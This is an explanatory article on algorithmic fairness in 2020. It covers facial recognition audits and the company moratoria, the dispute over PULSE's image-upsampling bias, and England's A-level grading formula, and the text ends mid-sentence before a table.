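# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2020

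## The fairness research field in 2020 and the facial recognition moratoria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat people and groups justly, and of how to measure and correct unjust treatment. These systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and many learn their behaviour from examples, called training data. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists work on the subject, and until 2020 they argued about it mostly at research conferences. That year, the arguments affected company policy, national politics and researchers' jobs. An early example was facial recognition, which three of the largest technology companies in the United States stopped or suspended selling, in whole or in part, in June 2020.

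The field's main empirical tool is the audit, a test, often run by outsiders, that compares a system's errors across groups of people. An auditor needs a set of cases with known answers, a record of which group each person belongs to, and the system's outputs, but not its code. Auditors count errors by group because a system that is right on 95% of faces overall may still be wrong on a third of the faces in a small group.

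Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as an error rate, be equal across groups. People who agree on this principle can disagree sharply about which statistic to equalize. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

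Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A, it correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who would not reoffend, a rate of 20%. In group B, it correctly flags 160 people and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who would not reoffend, a rate of 5%. The first two rates are the same for both groups, but the third is four times higher for group A. When groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect tool could equalise all three.

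### From FAT* to FAccT

The field's central meeting is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which began in 2018 and was called FAT* for short. It met in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020. In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020), who had attended every year, found the programme noticeably less dominated by computer science. The organisers had added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, as well as CRAFT sessions for critiques of the field's blind spots.

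One CRAFT session was titled "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy". Its organisers pointed to the push for moratoria on facial recognition, which would suspend its sale or use for a fixed time or until a stated condition was met. According to Shin, panellists discussed giving technology workers more power to refuse projects, making released models harder to copy, and regulating AI somewhat like weapons. Shin thought the conference should invite the companies that researchers criticised most rather than ostracise them.

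The conference then changed its name to FAccT. According to its website, it did so after the 2020 meeting to be more inclusive, following a year-long process with community input. Its bylaws (FAccT, 2020) date the change to 25 January, two days before the meeting opened. The organisers most likely settled on the name just before the Barcelona meeting and began using it just after.

What the field should study remained an open question after the name change. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 and found a disproportionate focus on machine learning and quantitative definitions of fairness, which left less room for policy and governance. They also surveyed members, who raised concerns about weak real-world impact and close ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey is a poor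 guide to how common those views were. The field did have close ties to industry. Timnit Gebru, for example, who co-authored the field's best-known audit, worked at Google until her disputed exit in December 2020.

### What the audits had tested

Public debate in June 2020 confused three technologies that work differently. Face classification assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, and does not involve identity. Face verification compares one face with one photograph, as a passport gate does. Face identification searches a database for the people who most resemble the face in a picture, such as a detective's still from a shop camera. Only verification and identification can produce a false match, in which the software treats photographs of two different people as showing the same person.

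Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) audited commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. It tested them on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which the researchers had labelled by sex and skin type. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 34.7% for IBM, 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft, while no product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

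Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*. The companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the original audit had not covered. One of these, Amazon's Rekognition, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. This pattern suggests that publicity about a named product led its maker to fix it, though five companies are too few to be sure.

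Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different function from matching faces, and that the result therefore revealed nothing about how police used Rekognition. Amazon was right on the narrow technical point, since neither study tested a police search. But the studies did show that a large company could sell a face product without noticing, or without fixing, a very large gap in accuracy between groups, which is a reason to test its other face products too.

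The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested identification in 2018 by using Rekognition to search a database of 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, a result that Fortune (2020) recalled when Amazon changed its policy two years later. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches. Amazon disputed the test because the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. The default was 80%, and Amazon recommended 99% for police. A higher threshold would have removed many of the matches, but police customers would also get the 80% setting unless they changed it, and the software did not enforce the recommendation.

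In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published a study far larger than any of these (NIST, 2019). It tested verification and identification, covering nearly 200 algorithms and about 18 million photographs from mugshot, visa, immigration and border files. NIST found differences between groups in a majority of the algorithms, and the gaps were much larger for false matches than for misses, which are failures to link two photographs of the same person. In verification, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST tested identification on 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. In that test, according to Price (2019), African American women had the highest rates of false matches, though not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms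 were also among the most accurate.

Critics could cite the size of the typical gap in those findings, while the industry could cite the best-performing algorithms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discussed one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stressed that both rates were tiny.

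Whether a false match rate is tiny depends on how the software is used. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes a false match in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons. A passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, would let through about one impostor in 10,000. A search of one million photographs, with one comparison for each, would yield about 100 false matches, or about 1,000 for a person from a group with ten times the rate. In practice, a vendor can raise the threshold for a large database, which reduces false matches but increases misses. In its guidance on database searches, NIST reserves such thresholds for automated uses like aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in. In a police investigation after a crime, the software typically returns a ranked list of lookalikes whether or not the culprit is in the database, and an officer has to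 reject the wrong ones.

### The June 2020 pledges

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020, and protests against police violence spread across the country. Within three weeks, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on facial recognition. IBM (2020) did so in a letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, to five members of Congress working on police reform. Amazon posted a two-paragraph statement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke at a *Washington Post* online event, and the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported his terms.

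| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers affected | All | Police | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Until the condition below |
| Exceptions | None in the letter | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | None stated |
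| Condition for ending | None | None, but a hope that Congress would legislate within the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM's pledge was the broadest and the hardest to interpret, because the letter did not define "general purpose". ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that the company would keep supporting existing clients. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* says the company would also stop developing and researching the technology.

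The companies had barely been selling much of what they gave up. CNBC reported at the time that facial recognition had brought IBM little revenue, and Smith acknowledged that Microsoft had no police departments as customers for it. Amazon did have some, including a sheriff's office in Oregon, and its statement reversed what Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called a long-time defence of police use. Most departments bought their systems from specialist vendors, which continued to sell them. One of these vendors, Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web, said it would stay in the market.

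Microsoft's pledge also did not clearly cover federal agencies. A week after the company announced it, the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell its facial recognition software to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which ran a pilot in 2018 but had not bought the software. When asked whether the pledge covered such agencies, Smith said only that none was then a customer and that Microsoft would not let its technology put fundamental rights at risk, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, called for the government to bar Microsoft from federal contracts for refusing to sell to the police, and President Trump reposted his message.

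The companies argued that voluntary refusals could not solve the problem and that Congress had to act. Smith argued that Black Americans would be no better protected if every responsible company left the market to less scrupulous ones. IBM wanted police systems to be tested for bias, with outside audits and published results. Smith favored a law like the one Washington State had passed in March 2020, which requires vendors to let others test their products and generally requires police to get a warrant.

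Civil liberties groups agreed that Congress should act but wanted a different law. Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020) quoted Matt Cagle of the ACLU, who wanted legislators to stop police use of facial recognition altogether and accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would "legitimize and expand" it. The privacy organisation EPIC, which published *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), was also campaigning for a ban.

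The underlying disagreement was about what was wrong with facial recognition. If the problem is that it makes more errors for some groups than for others, testing and better software can fix it, and regulation makes sense. If the problem is that police can identify anyone from a picture, a more accurate system makes it worse. The audits bear almost entirely on the first problem. The cause of unequal errors was also disputed, as an argument over an image program called PULSE showed later that month.

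### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 24 June 2020 the *New York Times* reported what was then the first known wrongful arrest in the United States resulting from a false facial recognition match. In January, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home and held him for about 30 hours over the theft of watches from a shop. State police had searched a database with a blurred still from the shop's camera, and the software had returned Williams's old driving licence photograph among its candidates. Detectives then showed a line-up including that photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked Williams.

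The software made one error and people made several more, each treating the previous step as stronger evidence than it was. A line-up built around a lookalike is a weak check because the witness is likely to choose the lookalike. The software came from a specialist vendor, so none of that month's pledges would have prevented the arrest. Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

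### Where the pledges stand

No federal law passed during the year of Amazon's suspension, and in May 2021 the company extended it until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The suspension was still in force in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated in May 2026, but its scope is narrower than the 2020 announcement implied. The terms bar police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. Another clause sets conditions, such as staff training and public disclosure, for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations. Together, the clauses seem to allow its use by investigators who do not work for a police department.

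In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project called Tyr. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever applied to police departments' criminal investigations and that nothing in the inventory pointed to a breach. The inventory described searching images for items such as weapons and nudity and did not mention faces. The FBI declined to comment. But Amazon's 10 June statement did not limit the moratorium to criminal investigations, and Computer Weekly found that wording in archived copies of Amazon's terms only from 26 June 2020.

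The pledge does not cover military use. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Amazon replied that it cannot see what customers run on its service. The leaked documents do not establish that Rekognition determined any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

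Microsoft wrote its refusal into the documentation for its face recognition services, and by 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, as Biometric Update noted. Congress has not passed the law that Smith asked for, so the condition for ending the pledge remains unmet. IBM's promise had no end date, but it covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 the company won a British government contract worth about $70 million for a biometrics platform that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that the contract was consistent with its letter.

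Senator Ed Markey and others first introduced a bill in Congress for a federal moratorium in June 2020. Markey, Senator Jeff Merkley and three members of the House reintroduced it on 25 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*. The bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and would tie some federal grants to matching bans in the states. According to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, agencies could use such systems only with explicit authorisation from Congress.

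The use of facial recognition has since spread. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that 15 police departments had arrested people after facial recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It also found that for two years officers in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras. Immigration agents have gone further than most police. *404 Media* reported in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given its officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares the face of a person in front of them with about 200 million images in government databases.

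By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect on video was visibly not pregnant. Mills reported that the ACLU filed two more wrongful arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida. Nine is a minimum, because a case is counted only if the defendant learns that police used the software, which police often do not disclose. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of searches, which is not available.

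Algorithms have become much more accurate since 2019, and NIST now tracks the differences between groups continuously. Its *FRTE Demographics* web page, whose results table was last updated in March 2025, lists scores for how much each verification algorithm's false matches and misses vary by age, sex and race. A buyer can therefore choose a product with small gaps, but nothing requires a police force to do so or to replace an old one. In late 2025 the British government published a test of the software behind its national police database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects (9.9% of Black women).

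## PULSE and the dispute over where bias comes from

The audits of face software showed how large the gaps between groups were, but not what caused them. In late June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about the cause, over an upsampling program called PULSE that five researchers at Duke University had built. PULSE produces a detailed image from a low-resolution one by filling in the missing detail. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

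### How PULSE works

PULSE can turn a 16-by-16-pixel image of a face into a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel one, producing about 4,000 pixels for each one in the input. A great many detailed faces shrink to the same small image, so no method can tell from that image alone which face was the original. Earlier programs learned from pairs of small and large photographs to keep the average error per pixel low. The safest answer by that measure is an average of all the faces that fit, which is blurred.

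Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, set a different goal: a sharp, realistic face that shrinks to the input, whether or not it resembles the original. They took a ready-made generator of faces, StyleGAN, which the chip company Nvidia had trained on FFHQ, a set of face photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, the first network can turn a list of random numbers into the face of someone who does not exist. PULSE searches for a list that meets this condition:

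||DS(G(z)) − I_LR|| ≤ ε

Here z is the list of numbers and G is the generator, so G(z) is a detailed face. DS is the operation that shrinks that face, and I_LR is the low-resolution input. The double bars measure the difference between the two small images, and ε is the largest difference allowed, which PULSE sets at 0.001.

The search starts from a random z. PULSE generates a face from z, shrinks it, compares the result with the input and adjusts z to reduce the difference. It does this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. If the difference is still larger than ε, the search has failed. A new starting point can lead to a different face that fits equally well.

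Not every z gives a realistic face, so PULSE also restricts where it searches. In StyleGAN, z is a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. If each number comes from a standard bell curve, its square averages 1. The squares then add up to about 512, so the point nearly always lies near the surface of a sphere with a radius of √512, or about 22.6. A generator trained on such points gives unreliable results elsewhere. Earlier researchers had used a penalty to discourage improbable points, but that penalty pulls the search towards the centre, where almost no random point falls. Menon and colleagues kept the search on the sphere. They loosened the scheme by giving each of the generator's 18 layers its own list of numbers, with a penalty for differences among the lists, because a single list could not match the inputs well enough.

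Forty raters gave PULSE's faces an average realism score of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for actual photographs and 2.92 for the best rival method. PULSE did worse than simple interpolation, which only smooths between pixels, on a standard measure of closeness to the original, but its developers had not aimed for closeness. They warned in Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) that PULSE could not turn a blurred security photograph into a picture of the real person. PULSE was therefore not trying to recognise Obama, and the complaint was that the faces it invented were so often white.

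### The exchange on Twitter

On 19 June the programmer Denis Malimonov posted Face Depixelizer, a version of PULSE that anyone could run online. The next day a Twitter user called Chicken3gg posted the Obama result. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, then ran PULSE on his own computer and got white women from pixelated pictures of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu. Ness told Vice, in *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI’s Racial Bias Problem*, that the problem was familiar but more poignant in this case because Obama's face was recognisable even when pixelated.

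Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, wrote on 21 June that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said FFHQ consisted mainly of pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit and was technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, replied the same day, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She added that she was tired of explaining this to colleagues who did not listen.

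On 22 June LeCun replied in a thread of 17 posts, which Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient along with many of the responses. LeCun said he had not meant that data were the only cause of bias, and listed four others: the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the objective it is trained to meet and the way people deploy it. But he maintained that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. He ended the thread with a request to discuss such questions unemotionally and not to assume bad intent, and Gebru answered that she had better things to do.

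Much of the argument was then about how LeCun had spoken to Gebru. His critics objected that he had lectured an expert on her own subject. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, added that asking a Black woman not to be emotional played on a stereotype and drew attention away from her point. Defenders thought LeCun had been patient and argued in good faith, and that people were attacking a position he did not hold. On 25 June LeCun praised Gebru's work and apologised "that the way I communicated here became the story". Gebru replied that the apology did not acknowledge the problem, and that the way he communicated had become the story because it fitted a pattern of marginalisation. On 28 June LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter and asked people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* reported.

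Both had a stronger case than their first posts suggested. LeCun pointed out that engineers used to design by hand the features a system looked for, and could build their own assumptions into them. Deep networks learn their features from raw pixels, and choosing one general-purpose architecture over another doesn't obviously favor any group of people. That leaves the data as the most likely main source of bias. Nothing in PULSE's condition refers to race, and its search can only return faces that the generator produces. LeCun also proposed a remedy, which was to show the network each category of people equally often during training.

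Gebru did not deny that the data were skewed. In a tutorial at the main computer vision conference that month, she had said that many researchers now accepted the need for diverse datasets but that their understanding had stopped there. VentureBeat quoted her as saying, "Fairness is about society as well." On this view, balancing a dataset does not settle who decides to build a face system, who it is tested on or who it harms. A police force that should not have such a system could still use one trained on perfectly balanced data.

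Other researchers raised a narrower objection that experiments could settle. Yoav Goldberg, who works on natural language processing, wrote that systems often amplify a small bias in their data. If so, the method also causes bias.

### What the authors' checks showed

Within days Menon and colleagues added a section on bias and a model card to their paper. A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, limits and performance across groups. Gebru had helped introduce model cards in 2019. The card for PULSE described the face version as an art project and unsuitable for identifying anyone.

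The authors considered several explanations. StyleGAN might have placed people of colour away from the part of the sphere where PULSE looked, so they changed the sphere's radius. The search might have missed faces that were there, so they restarted it from many random points. Neither change had any apparent effect, but they gave no figures for either test. They concluded that the bias most likely came from StyleGAN itself, and cited a study by Joni Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

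Another possibility was that PULSE failed more often on some groups. The authors tested this on FairFace, a collection of photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial categories, using 100 photographs per group. The search succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87% and 90.2% of faces in each of the other five groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, which does not fit the simple explanation that the system works best for white people. But a search counted as successful whenever PULSE found a face that matched the input when shrunk, even if it produced a white face from a Black person's photograph.

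These numbers do not measure whether race was preserved, and the authors had not retrained the system. Some press coverage misread them. The newsletter article *Image Resolution in Black and White* presented them as accuracy with respect to race after training on more diverse data.

The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model with a different search, starting from different random points, and got more varied faces from the pixelated Obama, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). This seems to contradict the authors' restart test. Klingemann posted a few pictures rather than counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. But the pictures show that StyleGAN could produce suitable faces that were not white, so the search had some influence on the result.

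Later studies of the generators also point to more than one cause. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that a successor to StyleGAN roughly preserved the racial mix of its training photographs, as LeCun's account would predict. But the mix became more skewed when the researchers applied truncation, a common setting that reduces variety to produce cleaner images. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that StyleGAN3's discriminator, the network that judges whether images are real, gave systematically lower scores to faces of certain races. The researchers also found evidence that the training data did not fully explain this bias.

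### Cats, dogs and amplification

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, showed with a simple calculation how a method can turn a majority into a monopoly. Suppose 80% of the animals in a collection are dogs and 20% are cats, and a program has to restore blurred pictures of them. The blur is so heavy that even the most cat-like picture is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. For that picture, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a dog as

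(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 2/3

The probability is even higher for every other picture. A program built to be right as often as possible will therefore always draw a dog, which makes it right 80% of the time but wrong about every cat.

Jalal and colleagues instead recommend posterior sampling, which means choosing an output at random, in proportion to how probable each possible original is given the input. For the most cat-like picture, it would produce a cat one time in three. The drawback is that it will sometimes produce a cat when a dog was the better guess.

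In experiments, PULSE behaved much like the program that always picks the majority, although it does not calculate these probabilities. Jalal and colleagues trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then shrank 500 dog pictures and 125 cat pictures to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and only 10 of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the training mix and the test set, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and 1 of 500 cats into a dog. In the first test, posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. It made more errors than PULSE, 129 against 111, but they were split almost evenly between the two species.

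Equal numbers of errors can still mean unequal error rates. Posterior sampling got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues proved that when one group is a majority and the inputs do not perfectly distinguish it from the others, no method can both have equal error rates for every group and produce groups in their true proportions. With 80 dogs and 20 cats, for example, a program can keep the totals the same only if it turns as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs. If it turns 10 of each, it gets one in eight dogs wrong but half the cats. If it instead gets 10% of each species wrong, 8 dogs become cats and 2 cats become dogs, so the output has 74 dogs and 26 cats. The choice resembles the one over the COMPAS risk scores, where equalising one statistic made another unequal.

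Images of people pose a further difficulty because nobody can say definitively which groups to count. With blurred inputs, a method cannot in general equalize error rates both when Asian people are counted as one group and when South Asians and East Asians are counted separately. Posterior sampling needs no list of groups, which Jalal and colleagues regard as its chief advantage. They also acknowledge that it leaves minorities with the higher error rate, and that a method could pass their tests while drawing every minority face badly.

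### Retraining on balanced faces

Nobody trained PULSE on faces from Senegal, but Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, came close to the test LeCun had proposed. They trained five upsampling methods twice, once on FairFace and once on a subset that they called UnfairFace, in which more than 80% of the faces were white, as in common face datasets. Then they enlarged 1,400 test photographs, 200 from each of seven racial categories, from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. A classifier judged whether each output belonged to the same category as the original. These are the shares of faces for which it did not:

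| Method | Trained on skewed faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, which predicts the generator's input directly | 56% | 37% |
| The same method, modified for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM, a diffusion method, which forms an image by removing noise in steps | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |

LeCun's explanation fits some of these methods. Training on balanced photographs nearly halved the diffusion method's errors, moving it from the worst of the five to among the best, but it helped PULSE only a little. When all five methods were trained on the same skewed photographs, their error rates ranged from 33% to 68%, a gap that the data cannot explain. Posterior sampling performed best on skewed data, though its images tended to be blurry.

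In a second test, which came even closer to LeCun's prediction, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged many faces together and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, so that the input held almost no information about race. After training on the skewed set, PULSE and the diffusion method made nearly every face white. Training PULSE on the balanced set removed the white default, as LeCun expected, but created another. It produced no white faces, and almost all its outputs fell into two categories, Southeast Asian and Latino.

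The experiment has weaknesses. The balanced set was about four times the size of the skewed one, so some of the improvement may be due to more data rather than better balance. The classifier was right only about 71% of the time on FairFace, and although the researchers used only test photographs that it had labelled correctly, it could still mislabel the outputs. Even so, the differences between methods are too large to dismiss, and so is the effect of the data on most of them, though its size varies by method. None of the five methods treated the groups equally by the researchers' statistical tests, even after balanced training.

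Later research has found similar problems in related technologies. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) reports racial bias in neural networks that compress face photographs into very small files. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) found that training recognition software on small, degraded images made it more accurate on average but did not consistently narrow racial gaps in false matches.

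The question of proportions is harder for text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, because there is no original face to compare with the output. *FairImagen* (2025) reduces demographic bias without retraining the generator, though its developers caution that it is not a complete solution. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose the target, which can be equal numbers from each group, real-world statistics or some other mix. In one example, a language model estimates that doctors are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black, and the system generates pictures to match. A user who does not want the pictures to reproduce the profession's present make-up can choose equal numbers instead.

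No such experiment can test Gebru's wider argument, which was about the people and institutions that build and use these systems, but the history of PULSE lends it some support. The researchers had evaluated their program on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that is almost 90% white, because it was the accepted benchmark for the task. They did not notice the problem until the public could try the program. Deborah Raji, Buolamwini's co-author on the second face audit, told The Verge that this negligence was astounding and probably reflected who gets to build such systems. She also objected to LeCun's suggestion that bias should worry engineers more than researchers, because companies often build products directly on published research. LeCun replied that he had never denied that research helps set norms for engineers.

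Fabian Offert thought a better dataset would not have been enough. Offert's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* argued that enlarging unrecognisable faces has no legitimate use outside entertainment, and that police would eventually use such a tool to identify people, despite any disclaimers from its makers.

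## The A-level grading algorithm

A formula set A-level grades in England in August 2020 because there were no exams that summer. Students take A levels at about 18, usually in three subjects, and most university offers depend on the grades, so the formula helped to decide who went to university and where. About 275,000 students received calculated grades, and four days later the government dropped those grades in response to protests.

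The press and the protesters correctly called the system an algorithm, but it involved no machine learning. It was a statistical formula that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had set out in advance. Under Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), the exam boards had to follow it step by step, and anyone with the data could have calculated a class's grades on a spreadsheet.

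### What the government asked for

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer's exams to slow the spread of the coronavirus. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and to keep their national distribution close to that of earlier years.

For every subject, Ofqual asked each school and college to rank its students and to give each one a centre assessment grade, the grade the school judged the student would most likely have achieved. Ofqual gave its reasons in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages published on results day. Earlier studies had found that about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third too high and a sixth too low, but that teachers were good at putting students in order. The formula therefore used the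 ranking and ignored the teachers' grades in all but small classes.

The teachers' grades were generous and would have put 37.7% of entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted what a student could do on a good day. Even careful predictions can inflate results overall. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. The best prediction for each is a B, but about four would get a C.

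### How the formula worked

For each subject at each school, the exam boards calculated what share of the students should get a given grade or a higher one:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p) = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade or higher in the subject from 2017 to 2019. The terms q and p adjust for differences in ability between this year's students and earlier ones. To calculate them, the boards sorted past students nationally into ten bands by their average result at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, and tabulated how each band had done in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's example table, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band and 1.1% of the bottom one. Applying the table to the school's past students gives p, the share who would have reached the grade if the school had matched the national pattern. Applying it to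 this year's students gives q.

The last term, r, is the fraction of students whose GCSE records the boards could find. They calculated it separately for past and current students and used the lower figure. If r is 0, the school gets its past results again.

For example, a class might have 20 students at a school where 10% of students in earlier years got an A or better, so C = 10%. This year's students have better GCSE results than earlier students did, so q (12%) is higher than p (8%). The school has records for three-quarters of this year's class, so r = 0.75. Then P = 10% + 0.75 × (12% − 8%) = 13%, or 2.6 of the 20 students.

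The boards then went down the school's ranking and gave out grades to match the predicted shares as closely as they could with whole numbers of students. In the invented class, the top three students get an A or better. Finally, the boards gave every student a notional mark, based on how far inside a grade the student's rank fell, and adjusted the cut-offs nationally so that each subject's results matched a national prediction. The third student in the invented class is only just inside the 13%, and would be the first to lose the A if the national cut-off rose.

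A student's own GCSE results affected the class's share of each grade but did not determine that student's grade, so the formula could hold down a strong student's grade at a school with weak past results. Suppose nobody at a school has got an A* in a subject for three years, so C = 0. This year's 20 students match their predecessors, except that one is in the top GCSE band instead of the fifth. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, against 0.5% of the fifth. One such student in 20 raises q by about 1.8 percentage points, which gives the class about a third of an A*, rounded down to none. Even if teachers ranked the student first and predicted an A*, the student could get one only through a favourable national adjustment.

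The formula could fail a student because earlier students at the school had failed. In Ofqual's worked example, a school enters 35 students, and 4 of its 89 earlier students had failed. The formula gives this year's class one fail, which goes to the student ranked 35th, whatever grade the teachers proposed.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when a school has entered only a handful of students, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Students kept their teachers' grades if the mean was below 5, and the formula alone determined grades if it was above 15. Between those values, the exam boards blended the teachers' grade distribution with the formula's, giving the teachers' less weight as the mean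 rose. For example, a class of 3 with 9 students in earlier years has a mean of 4.5 and keeps its teachers' grades. A class of 8 with 24 students in earlier years has a mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

Ofqual knew that letting teachers' grades stand for small classes would raise those classes' results. It considered offsetting this by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided that would be unfair to the students in them. The effect was large in some subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries small enough for teachers' grades to stand, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had entries that small, and the share of A* grades was 0.2 points above the prediction.

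Private schools tend to have smaller classes than state schools and to teach more of the rarer subjects. Ofqual reported these shares of A-level grades at A or A*:

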